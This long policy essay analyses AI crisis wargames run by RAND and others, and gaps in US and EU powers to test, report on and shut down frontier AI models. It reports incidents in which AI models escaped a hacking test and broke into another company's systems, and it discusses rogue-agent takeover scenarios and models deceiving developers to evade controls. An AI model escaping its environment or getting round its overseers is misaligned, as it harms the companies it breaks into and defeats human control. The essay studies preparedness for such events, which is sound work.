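Race games let players see how a policy can fail over time. In a two-hour crisis exercise, a group can recommend an export ban, a secret cyber operation or a generous deal with an AI company, and the session ends before anyone has to deal with the reaction. In Intelligence Rising, the ban gives China a reason to turn its attention to Taiwan, the operation leads other teams to hide their research, and the company may have more money than the government by the time officials want to impose conditions. The rules or the facilitator determine the size of each effect, but an opposing player with different goals often chooses the response, which tests a plan better than a fixed script does.

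The games also show the value of acting early. Many of the measures that players in RAND's exercises wanted during a crisis, such as arrangements with companies and a channel to Beijing, are available on the first turn of a race, when they are easier to set up and no one is about to win. By the end, hurried negotiations usually failed to satisfy both governments, even when all the players understood the danger. Facilitators associated the best outcomes with trust built over years and agreements that each side could verify, neither of which players can establish in an exercise that starts with a crisis.

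The short exercises handle practical detail better than race games do. A race game resolves the nationalisation of an AI company with a dice roll, and a cyberattack by comparing two numbers. Players don't have to say which law the President would use, who would run the company the next morning or which water plants to disconnect. RAND's players got stuck on such questions, and each time they found something that a real agency could fix.

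Organisers could combine the two methods by stopping a race game just before its final turn and giving the situation to serving officials as a crisis. Each delegation would receive only what the matching team in the game knew. The officials would inherit broken promises, a stolen model and a rival with reason to be afraid, and they would have two hours to find out which of their powers were still effective.

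## Whether governments have the powers and staff that players asked for

Officials facing such a crisis would have many legal powers, though legislators wrote most of them for wars, embargoes and ordinary cyberattacks. They would have relatively few people who could tell them whether an alarming claim about AI was true. Five gaps came up in more than one exercise.

| Gap | Where players ran into it |
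|---|---|
| Testing AI claims independently | Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, the FlowGPT sessions |
| Getting information from developers | Robot Insurgency, the FlowGPT sessions, CISA's exercises |
| Deciding when an incident is a crisis | The FlowGPT sessions, the Ottawa workshop |
| Ordering a shutdown | Robot Insurgency, the Ottawa workshop |
| Reaching rival governments | Robot Insurgency, the FlowGPT sessions, the Ottawa workshop |

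Sometimes no law gives officials the power they want. In other cases the power exists, but nobody has used it for AI or the agency that holds it is short of staff. Only a legislature can grant a new power, but government lawyers can study an untested one in a few weeks, and officials can practice using it in an afternoon.

### Testing what a company says about its model

Players in Two Moonshots wanted someone to check whether an American company had really built AGI. The United States already has an office for this kind of work, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration renamed later in 2026. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* describes it as industry's main contact in government for testing frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic made testing agreements with the government in 2024, and Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind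 followed in May 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*.

CAISI's staff include some of the strongest technical people in Washington, but no company or agency has to act on what they find, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. CAISI had apparently tested one of two Anthropic models days before the government cut off access to both in June 2026. Its results seem to have had little influence on that decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders were fighting over. RAND's exercises hide this problem because the players listen to an expert who briefs them at the start of every turn.

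CAISI is also short of money. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and a loan adds about $5 million. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) puts the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute at about $88 million, nearly six times that total. The think tank IFP considers $15 million too little for the work CAISI is supposed to do. More money might not be enough, since slow and rigid federal hiring rules keep skilled people out, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

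The office has also been unstable. The White House removed one director after four days, and his successor resigned after a few months. By November CAISI had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its assessments, and was reporting informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Being closer to the President could bring CAISI more influence and funding, but it could also make its findings easier to suppress. In June, Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, had asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing, noting that its public reports had exposed security flaws in Chinese models.

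An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June gives part of the testing to the NSA. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

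The NSA knows a lot about hacking, so its tests would be useful in Cyber Surprise or the FlowGPT crisis. They would be much less useful for assessing a model that helps people design viruses or a claim to have built AGI. The administration finalised the voluntary terms in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much access developers had agreed to give.

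Unlike CAISI, the European Commission has a legal right to evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission do this when a developer's documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or when it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers who refuse.

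The US government falls short of what players asked for, though more in authority, money and stability than in expertise. In Europe, the Commission's powers partly fill this gap, provided it has enough engineers to use them.

### Making developers share what they know

No general federal law requires American AI developers to tell the government what their models can do or when one misbehaves. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed a narrower requirement. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order about 15 months later, on his first day back in office.

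This power has been abandoned, and a later President could try to use it again. But it would be an unreliable basis for crisis planning, because no court ruled on whether the Act allows this use, and most of the Act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

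The second turn of Robot Insurgency comes a week after the attack, so a 15-day reporting deadline would be too late to help. The 24-hour rule would probably apply, since people died in Los Angeles, but a company can report the attack only if it knows its model was responsible.

This happened in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a hacking test and into Hugging Face's systems. CNAS concludes from the available evidence that OpenAI did not know about the intrusion until roughly a week later, when Hugging Face described it publicly. Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, repaired the flaws and told law enforcement. No federal agency had been overseeing the more capable model, because OpenAI had not released it.

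Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which its models had entered other companies' systems. Congressman Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, notes the important difference that a contractor had left internet access open to Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's models had broken through a barrier. At both companies, the incidents went unnoticed for a time, and a shorter reporting deadline would not have led to earlier detection. CNAS also wants companies to disclose how they monitor their models, which would at least tell officials who is likely to notice an escape.

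California's law may not cover the July incident. The law covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless a test was designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking, though presumably not an escape, so lawyers could dispute whether the exception applies.

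Congress may also limit what states can do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would stop states from adding incident-reporting duties. One sponsor has since outlined a version that would keep stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The sponsor had not published the text by late November.

US law gives the government more ways to find the victims of cyberattacks than to find the AI systems behind them. In 2022, Congress told CISA to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours. CISA can also subpoena internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable equipment. This subpoena power would have helped the RAND players who had no list of exposed systems, although CISA would have to find the equipment first.

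The gap that the FlowGPT players described was about to narrow in Europe, because the Commission's enforcement powers took effect a month after Shamir and colleagues published their findings. The AI Act already required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the Commission couldn't yet fine them for failing to do so. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act calls for a first report within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Staying silent would now be much riskier for a developer like FlowGPT's. The gap remains in the US outside the few states that have acted, and under either system a company can't report an escape it hasn't detected.

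### Deciding when an incident is a crisis

This gap exists partly because players did not know about existing rules or did not use them. A 2016 presidential directive defined "significant" cyber incidents as those likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as public health, the economy or national security, and described how federal agencies should coordinate their response. EU law defines a large-scale cybersecurity incident as one that exceeds a member state's capacity to respond, or that significantly affects at least two member states. Neither definition requires proof that the attackers used AI.

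European officials could have used that definition to agree on which cabinet decisions should follow. The EU has also begun to rehearse the next steps. Digital Watch reports that the June 2026 cyber exercise was the first test of the EU's updated crisis plan and its Cybersecurity Reserve, which provides emergency help from private security companies.

Two events in 2026 illustrate opposite limits of thresholds based on harm. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press described the week in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The effects looked rather like those in the first turn of Robot Insurgency.

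The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to hurried software repairs, part of a wider rush to fix flaws that AI had found. If officials had responded by disconnecting more systems, they would have added to the disruption. The high level of harm was a good reason to call a meeting that week, but officials could not have relied on it to decide how to respond.

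In the Hugging Face incident, the models reached some internal datasets and credentials but did little damage. It was still the first publicly known case of AI models escaping their test environment and hacking another company. A government that wants to react to such warnings needs a trigger based on what a model did, in addition to one based on how much damage it caused.

No such trigger exists in the United States. The NSA's classified threshold comes closest, but crossing it only makes a model eligible for voluntary early testing. Players who wanted a threshold for ordinary harm could mostly have used existing ones, but those who wanted a trigger based on AI behaviour or progress had found a gap.

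### The June order against Anthropic

The US government showed on 12 June 2026 that it could take a leading AI model offline within hours. That day, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using its newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

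The letter relied on export control law, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. The department had often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the breadth of this order was unprecedented.

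It is doubtful that existing export controls cover remote access to AI models. When someone abroad sends a prompt to a model in the United States and gets a reply, the model never leaves the company's servers. The Harvard Law Review calls it unsettled whether the company has exported anything. In January the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, a step that would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

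The order cut off Americans only because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality. Export licensing also does not stop AI agents that are already running on American servers, or stolen copies. The episode shows that the government can make a cooperative company's product unavailable, which is much less than the players in Robot Insurgency needed.

By the end of June the government had authorised releasing the models to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Europeans were more worried to discover that another government could cut off their access without asking. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that Europe needs alternatives for the people who defend its networks. The FlowGPT scenario, in which the leading model belongs to a national champion, did not include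 this problem.

### Emergency laws written for other emergencies

Older statutes might reach further than export controls, but each has an awkward limit.

| Power | What it allows | Limit in an AI crisis |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The President can block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest | The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad |
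| Defense Production Act | The President can put defence orders first and direct scarce goods and services | Designed to increase supply, not to stop a product |
| Communications Act, section 706 | The President can close or take over communications facilities | Wired networks require a state or threat of war |
| CISA directives | Homeland Security can order civilian federal agencies to secure their systems | No authority over private companies or military systems |
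| Federal Power Act, section 215A | The Energy Secretary can order emergency measures to protect the power grid | Covers only electricity |

RAND's players argued about which response would be wise for each possible attacker, but the first limit makes attribution more important than they realised, because the attacker's identity also affects which responses are legal. If China had launched the attack, the President could declare an economic emergency and might also be able to invoke the wartime power over wired networks. If the agents had escaped from an American company, neither law would clearly apply.

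A second problem with the economic emergency law is that it protects the exchange of information and personal communications. Federal judges relied on those protections in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. A company ordered to switch off a chatbot could make a similar argument.

Section 706 is the legal power closest to the internet shutdown that officials and researchers discussed in Ottawa. Its power over radio stations and devices applies in many kinds of national emergency, but most internet traffic travels through cables. Congress wrote the law before the internet existed, and no court has decided whether a data centre counts as a communications facility. Government lawyers could at least prepare an opinion on this before a crisis, so that a President wouldn't have to rely on one written overnight.

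The Defense Production Act may be more useful for getting help than for stopping anything. A President could use it to put the government's orders for computing power ahead of other customers' while defenders analysed the agents. The Act also gives companies some protection from antitrust lawsuits when they make voluntary agreements for national defence. The emergency management agency used this provision in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. RAND's players wanted a way to bring in AI companies at short notice. A voluntary agreement could provide one without a new law, though it would need a government sponsor and negotiations.

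CISA's directives are clear and well tested, but they apply only within the federal government. In June, Trump ordered Homeland Security to issue new directives for civilian federal systems within 30 days. The order's only provision for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities is to make security tools easier to get.

The government can order shutdowns in particular sectors, as its powers over the grid and to ground aircraft show. The FBI can also act more selectively. In an operation it disclosed in January 2024, it obtained court permission to remove malware from hundreds of American routers that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon was using. This closely resembles the targeted action RAND's players asked for, but the investigators knew what malware they were looking for and which routers had it. AI agents that move and change would be much harder to remove this way.

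Players were right that no single official can order a selective shutdown of cars, robots, factories and data centres. A statute granting that power would not be enough, because officials would still need a list of the machines and switches built into them, both of which RAND's players found missing.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems and to report certain incidents to Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends, but in late November it was still in committee.

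The bill would not have covered the incident that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast explains that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. The breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. For the bill to apply, the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, this would leave out a new model in its first months, when the developer knows least about how it behaves.

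The penalty for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day. That far exceeds the roughly $1.4 million a day earned by a company whose system brings in $500 million a year, but a company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might prefer to pay the fine while it argued in court. A company that complied could still switch off only the copies it controls.

A draft Senate bill from September would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Blocking a release is easier than recalling a model, but it wouldn't stop an accident that happens before release, like the one in July.

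### What Brussels can do about a released model

The European Commission has clearer powers under the AI Act. It can ask a developer to follow the rules, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the first turn of the FlowGPT scenario, a cabinet could therefore take its evidence to the Commission instead of relying on its influence over the company. This might suit ministers who didn't want to act openly against their own national champion.

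The second turn, with its open-weight rival, is much harder. The AI Act exempts many open models from some duties, but not models that pose a systemic risk, roughly those capable enough to cause harm across the EU. The Commission could tell the developer to stop offering the model, and pressure on hosting websites might make it harder to find. Neither step would affect copies that criminals already had.

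Law-abiding companies would obey a recall, so the Commission would face the same trade-off as a cabinet that restricted FlowGPT. The recall would slow some criminals but also deprive some defenders of the model. A fine would also be hard to collect if the developer was anonymous or had no business in Europe. The players were right about this gap, and no change in the law would close it, so governments have to act before release or prepare for the model to stay in circulation.

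### A channel to Beijing

RAND's players in 2025 wanted a back channel to China that officials could use if a rogue AI escaped. In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks about AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The agreement partly meets the players' request, at least on paper.

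After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that neither government's written statement mentioned this. An incident channel needs a more precise agreement, because both sides have to know which events justify a call, who will answer, and what technical information they can share without asking permission first.

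A channel can also fail for political reasons. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two countries had a defence telephone link. Regular test calls and joint exercises would make a refusal less likely, because officials would know the people at the other end.

Another difficulty is that a channel to Beijing is much less useful to a government that can't get answers quickly from its own companies. Suppose that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese company instead, and Beijing had called Washington the next day to ask who was responsible. The US government wouldn't have known, because OpenAI apparently didn't know either. If Washington had said so, Chinese officials might well have thought it was lying.

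### Proposals and their risks

Most published proposals address staff and information before new emergency powers. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends better funding for CAISI, contingency plans that would let the government act quickly, and regular tabletop exercises with companies and nonprofits. It also calls for a formal review after each incident and work with other countries, including adversaries, on how to respond during an incident. After the July breach, CNAS also called for mandatory incident reporting and for the June executive order's framework to cover models that companies use internally.

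The second of these improvements is the quickest, because the White House could make it without Congress. Participation would still be voluntary unless the administration changed that too. CAISI's funding will take longer. CNAS cites proposals of $59 million to $100 million a year, but a bill in the House would authorise only $20 million because of a spending ceiling.

RAND's *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) similarly recommends that the government keep wargaming, gain more AI expertise and access to models, and strengthen critical infrastructure. It also offers questions to help officials choose among diplomatic, financial, military and other responses. Adding the legal authority for each response, and the name of the official who can order it, would answer many of the questions on which RAND's players got stuck. Jackson argues that resilience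 could be a competitive advantage, because a country that recovers quickly from AI accidents keeps more of the technology's benefits.

New shutdown powers are more controversial, and the June order gives their critics a good example. The government's side said a trusted partner had got past the models' safeguards in a way that could help people build a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the problem was minor and that other public models had it too. The Defense Department was already in a bitter dispute with the company, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Rozenshtein describes the letter as lacking any standards, and whoever was right about the danger, outsiders couldn't rule out political motives.

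The order also took useful tools from people who had done nothing wrong. According to Rozenshtein, a control on the models themselves could even have barred some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, because they were foreign nationals. Safeguards can also obstruct legitimate users without any government order. Ondrejka (2026) reports in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that Hugging Face's security team ran into safety controls on commercial AI services while investigating the July breach. A broad shutdown during a cyberattack could deny AI tools to every defender at once.

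These are strong arguments against a vague power, but they don't support leaving the law as it is. The government cut off the models without a statute written for the purpose, and an article in Lawfare warns that an unprepared government may have to choose between a crackdown and acceptance. Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had himself called for a power to block dangerous models, along with protection against political favouritism.

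Under the law on grid emergencies, an emergency order lapses after 15 days unless the Energy Secretary renews it, and each renewal needs a new written finding by the President that the emergency continues. A shutdown order for an AI model could include the same protection, with the added condition that CAISI test the model during those 15 days and give its results to a judge as well as to the White House.

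## How design and recruitment shape the findings

People draw several inferences from tabletop exercises that are weaker than they look, for different reasons. One is that the country needs whatever players requested in a fictional scenario. For example, a member of Congress who wanted a shutdown power for AI could cite RAND's rogue-AI runs, in which all four groups asked for a way to switch off dangerous machines. Other people use exercises to predict what officials would do in a real crisis, or take officials' rehearsal of a disaster as a sign that one is coming.

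### From a request to a need

A request from players for a capability shows a real need only if the capability helps in the scenario and the scenario resembles something that could happen. The government must also lack any other way to do the job, and the capability must be worth more than whatever else the money could buy.

Players spend most of their time discussing whether a capability would help in the scenario. Their knowledge of what already exists is less reliable. For example, the European officials wanted agreed thresholds for a national crisis, although EU law already defined a large-scale cybersecurity incident. Players hardly discuss cost, because requests are free. No group had to give up disease surveillance to get a team of AI analysts. Giving players a fixed budget and a rough price for each capability would show which ones they would pay for.

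The briefing also steers players towards particular requests. The first decision that Smith and colleagues list for turn 1 of Robot Insurgency is how to respond when nobody knows whom to blame, and all four groups wanted faster attribution. The fictional government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems, and all four groups asked how to shut down only some of them. RAND's other scenarios have similar links between the briefing and what players requested.

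| Built into the scenario | What players then asked for |
|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency: the government can't tell who attacked | Rapid attribution |
| Robot Insurgency: officials are considering a general shutdown | Selective shutdown |
| Viral Uplift: an AI-made virus has caused a pandemic | Better disease surveillance |
| FlowGPT: ministers have no trustworthy way to test the model | Independent testing |

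These requests may still be right. An exercise has to pose some problem, and players could have answered that attribution was hopeless or that any shutdown would do more harm than the attack. But ideas that go beyond the briefing are more informative. In Robot Insurgency, players worked out for themselves that shutdown switches might threaten civil rights and that a switch might have to be physically part of the machine. Nothing in the exercise's outline suggests either idea.

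The list of options has a similar effect. Players in the simulated National Security Council debate courses of action that the organisers wrote and attributed to fictional staff. A committee given three military options and one diplomatic option will probably talk more about force than a committee given the reverse. This is realistic, since real principals also get lists of options from their staffs, but it makes it hard to separate the organisers' ideas from the players'. Organisers could largely solve the problem by having players write down their own proposals before they see the list, which would take about five minutes.

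Players also can't reject the premise. Smith and colleagues explain that they "chose to lean into" loss of control because people often describe the possible harm as very large, although it is unclear how it might happen. By turn 2, the agents are taking over factories around the world. A player can object that this is technically impossible, but the game continues anyway. Every request from that turn therefore depends on the assumption that AI agents can take over factories within about a week.

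Assuming an otherwise unchanged world favours the attacker because the defenders' tools don't improve, but it can also make the defenders look stronger than they are. Groups that played in 2025 assumed they would have help from the agencies of that time, but CISA had lost much of its staff by May 2026. Anyone using the findings now would need to check which of these assumptions still hold.

### Who comes to play

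RAND gave preference to officials who already worked on AI policy or were recommended by other invitees and its own AI experts. It chose analysts who were familiar with AI. This selection makes the discussion well informed, but it tends to leave out people who don't consider the subject important enough to spend two hours on.

Differences in who is willing to attend can skew a group. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of relevant officials think advanced AI is a serious danger. If 40 percent of them accept an invitation, but only 10 percent of the others do, four out of five players will be worried before the briefing starts. Recruiting through recommendations can skew the group further, since people tend to suggest colleagues who share their interests.

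Players' existing beliefs strongly affect the results. In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues found that players' advice on China depended on how much weight they gave to safety. An organiser could therefore probably change a group's majority recommendation by inviting different players, while keeping the same script. A short questionnaire before each session, asking players how likely and how dangerous they think AGI is, would let readers correct for some of this.

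Smith and colleagues count current and former officials together, so the number of serving officials is lower than their headline figures. The difference matters when players report that no plan exists, because former officials may not know what their department has written since they left, and serving officials may know of a classified plan that they can't mention to outside analysts. A mixed group can therefore conclude that there is no plan even though someone at the table knows of one. To check, organisers would need a session where everyone has the necessary security clearance, and the public would probably learn little about the result.

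### What officials would do in a real crisis

Players in RAND's exercises recommend a course of action to the President but get no reply, and their recommendations have no real consequences. For example, recommending an electromagnetic pulse doesn't cut power to any hospital or force anyone to resign.

It is hard to know whether an exercise makes players bolder or more measured than they would be in office. They may be bolder because their choices have no consequences and extreme proposals are more interesting to discuss. But they are also performing for colleagues and researchers, so some may sound more measured than they would in a real crisis after three nights without sleep. An analyst therefore can't correct for the distortion by assuming that real officials would do the same thing a little more cautiously.

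The same doubt applies to the race games. No team in Intelligence Rising delayed its most advanced AI over safety concerns, but a team that had done so would have lost only a game.

Exercises are better evidence of what officials don't know than of what they would choose in a real crisis. If, during an exercise, a Treasury official doesn't know whom to call at an AI company or a group can't name the law it would use, the same is almost certainly true outside it. These findings don't depend on how seriously players take the scenario, and anyone can check them afterward with a few phone calls.

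### The facilitator and the notes

Facilitators influence even a fully scripted exercise, because they choose which remarks to follow up. If a player mentions panic and the facilitator asks whether the government has a plan for it, the group will probably decide that it needs one. In RAND's sessions, the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, which gives such questions some extra authority.

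Intelligence Rising gives its facilitators much more power. The published study relies on the memories of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the study. The study describes limitations in both the game and its own method.

One person's beliefs can therefore enter the results several times. Suppose a facilitator thinks stealing AI secrets is fairly easy and lets each attempt succeed on a die roll of three or more. With one attempt in each of the 43 games, about 29 thefts would succeed. A facilitator who thought theft was difficult and required a five or six would see about 14. Either could honestly report how often theft had changed the race. This example is invented, but facilitators did set such odds during play. The facilitator who set the odds may also remember the successful thefts better because they fit a familiar story.

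RAND's notetakers have less influence over events, but they strongly shape what gets recorded. They listen for key issues, capabilities and playbooks, so nobody is assigned to record which existing arrangements players thought were good enough. If a group spent ten minutes agreeing that the power to ground aircraft works well, the findings would have no obvious place for that agreement.

Findings also change between the notes and the summary. Smith and colleagues write in their key takeaways that "many participants" thought the United States would need secure communications and backup systems. Their detailed findings attribute the point about communications to players in one of the four groups. They also write in the takeaways that participants noted the need to analyse AI models quickly, although the detailed section presents much of this as an implication of the discussion. Any summary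 loses detail, so these differences need not reflect bad intentions. But many officials will read only the takeaways, where they can mistake an analyst's inference for the advice of many principals.

Two analysts who didn't help write the scenario could sort the notes separately and report how often they agreed. Players could also spend the last ten minutes correcting and ranking a list of their own requests, though the analysts would still have drafted it.

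### Who pays for the exercises

RAND started the Robot Insurgency project itself and paid for it from operating income and gifts. Smith and colleagues name Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among the donors. Several, including Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. According to *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND's page about the unit that runs the exercises, donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations".

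Nothing in the published reports contradicts that statement. But even donors who don't influence findings affect what the public hears by choosing which research to fund. A centre funded to study the geopolitics of AGI will produce scenarios in which AGI matters. Far fewer donors would pay for an exercise in which an expensive AI programme disappoints and the government has to explain the waste, although officials may well need to practise that too.

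An organiser's own work can bias an exercise more than a donor's money can. The UK AI Security Institute helped develop the FlowGPT exercises, whose players asked for independent capacity to test AI models. Shamir and colleagues had good reason to report this, since players in all three countries struggled without that capacity. Still, an institute that tests models every day would probably think of a scenario in which a lack of testing causes problems.

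### From rehearsing a disaster to expecting one

AI companies have started to hold their own exercises. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access or even power and water. The planning focused on the political aftermath, including public anger at the companies' leaders and at President Trump for his reluctance to regulate AI.

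The planners assumed that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move quickly to shut AI down. They expected a shutdown to be difficult because much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure and anyone can already download open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the company runs preparedness exercises but said it did not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

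Curi also reported that many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. Later that day, Tech Times UK covered this under the headline *AI Companies Reportedly Expect a Major Disaster Within 12 Months* (2026), which presented the opinion of some unnamed insiders as the companies' expectation and linked it to their planning. The forecast deserves some weight, because people inside AI companies may know about unreleased models and near misses. But the exercises aren't further evidence for it, because they would be worth running even if a disaster were unlikely. A disaster with a one-in-fifty chance each year and a trillion dollars of damage would cost $20 billion a year on average, which would easily justify spending a few afternoons on exercises.

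Sean Lawson, a communication scholar who has written a book about exaggerated warnings of cyberattack, responded to the Axios report five days later in *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026). He argues that AI companies are repeating a script that American cybersecurity policy has followed for thirty years. In this script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only after the disaster unless fear of it prompts action sooner. He says journalists then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat, and readers assume that if such serious people are worried, they must have good reason.

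Lawson traces the name of RAND's "Day After" exercise method to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. RAND developed the method in the early 1990s. In one of its cyber exercises, published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States during a crisis in the Middle East. Thirty years later the United States was at war with Iran, and by Lawson's account cyberattacks had been the least effective part of Iran's response.

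That result counts against reading the 1996 scenario as a forecast. It is weaker evidence about whether the exercise was worth holding, since RAND wanted to find starting points for policy and some defences have since improved. Lawson's other examples also differ a lot. Eligible Receiver, in 1997, included real intrusions by an NSA team into Pentagon networks, so it exposed actual weaknesses, while *Cybergeddon* was a film. Grouping them shows how long people have told stories about cyber disaster, but a test on real networks shouldn't be put in the same category as a drama.

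He also thinks companies use such exercises as marketing aimed at members of Congress. The Axios report partly supports this. Curi found that the planning focused mainly on educating Congress, and that executives wanted to shape the laws politicians would turn to after a first catastrophe. A company that writes the emergency plan can use it to protect itself. But a warning that serves a company's interests can still be correct. In July, OpenAI's models did break out of a test and into another company's systems.

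Lawson had already made a related argument about attention in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (2026). It responds to the House Intelligence Committee's 2026 review of the 9/11 Commission's report, which compared AI with the "failure of imagination" that the commission had blamed for the September 11 attacks. Lawson argues that officials in the 1990s had imagined too much, and that their worries about cyberterrorism and chemical and biological weapons distracted them from the growing threat of Islamist terrorism. Those worries closely resemble the subjects of Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift.

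Exercises can distract senior officials, whose time is limited. But the fact that officials were focused on other threats doesn't prove that they would otherwise have found the September 11 plot. Within weeks of the attacks, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, so the officials who had worried about biological terrorism were not entirely wrong. Officials could sensibly respond to Lawson's criticism by practising ordinary crises as well as exotic ones. Lawson accepts that contingency planning is important and notes that political scientists have been making wargaming more systematic.

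### Which objections the organisers can answer

RAND usually defends the exercises by saying that they are meant to improve preparedness and don't make predictions. This is a good reply to the complaint that a scenario assumes a dangerous capability. A fire drill also assumes a fire, and people learn little by debating whether one will happen. The defence also answers journalists whose headlines present the exercises as forecasts, because organisers aren't responsible for forecasts they didn't make.

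Recruitment and note-taking matter even if the aim is only to find questions, because the questions depend on who takes part and what the analysts write down. Smith and colleagues at RAND also hope that enough runs of a scenario will let them judge which policies are best, which requires much better evidence than finding questions does.

The second defence is that repetition reveals stable patterns. Girven writes that every run adds data and shows where experts converge and diverge. Repetition does deal with accidents, such as one persuasive player or a badly worded answer from the briefer. It can't remove a bias that all the runs share. Suppose that 40 percent of officials would ask for attribution after a neutral briefing, but RAND's script raises this to 70 percent. With 48 players, a survey-style margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. With 480 players it would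 be about four. The larger study would be more precise about the wrong number. (The real margins would be wider, because players in a group influence one another.)

Stable patterns would be more convincing if they held across different scripts, organisers and recruitment methods. The best example so far may be the wish for independent testing, which appeared with different scenarios in the United States and Europe. But RAND or its European arm organised both sets of exercises, so another organiser still needs to check whether the pattern recurs.

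The most promising defence is Smith and colleagues' plan for later runs, in which players may get some of what earlier groups asked for, such as better-protected infrastructure or a written playbook. Seeing what players do with a capability would be much better than hearing them ask for it. A playbook also gives critics something specific to criticise, particularly if the players include the lawyers and engineers who would have to carry it out.

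But if RAND compares the new runs with those from spring 2025, it won't know what caused any difference, because the new runs will have different players who have lived through the incidents of 2026, and the organisers will have improved the script. A fair comparison requires running both kinds of group at the same time. None of these defences deals with the lack of real stakes, which limits every discussion of this kind.

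### Comparing groups with and without a shutdown power

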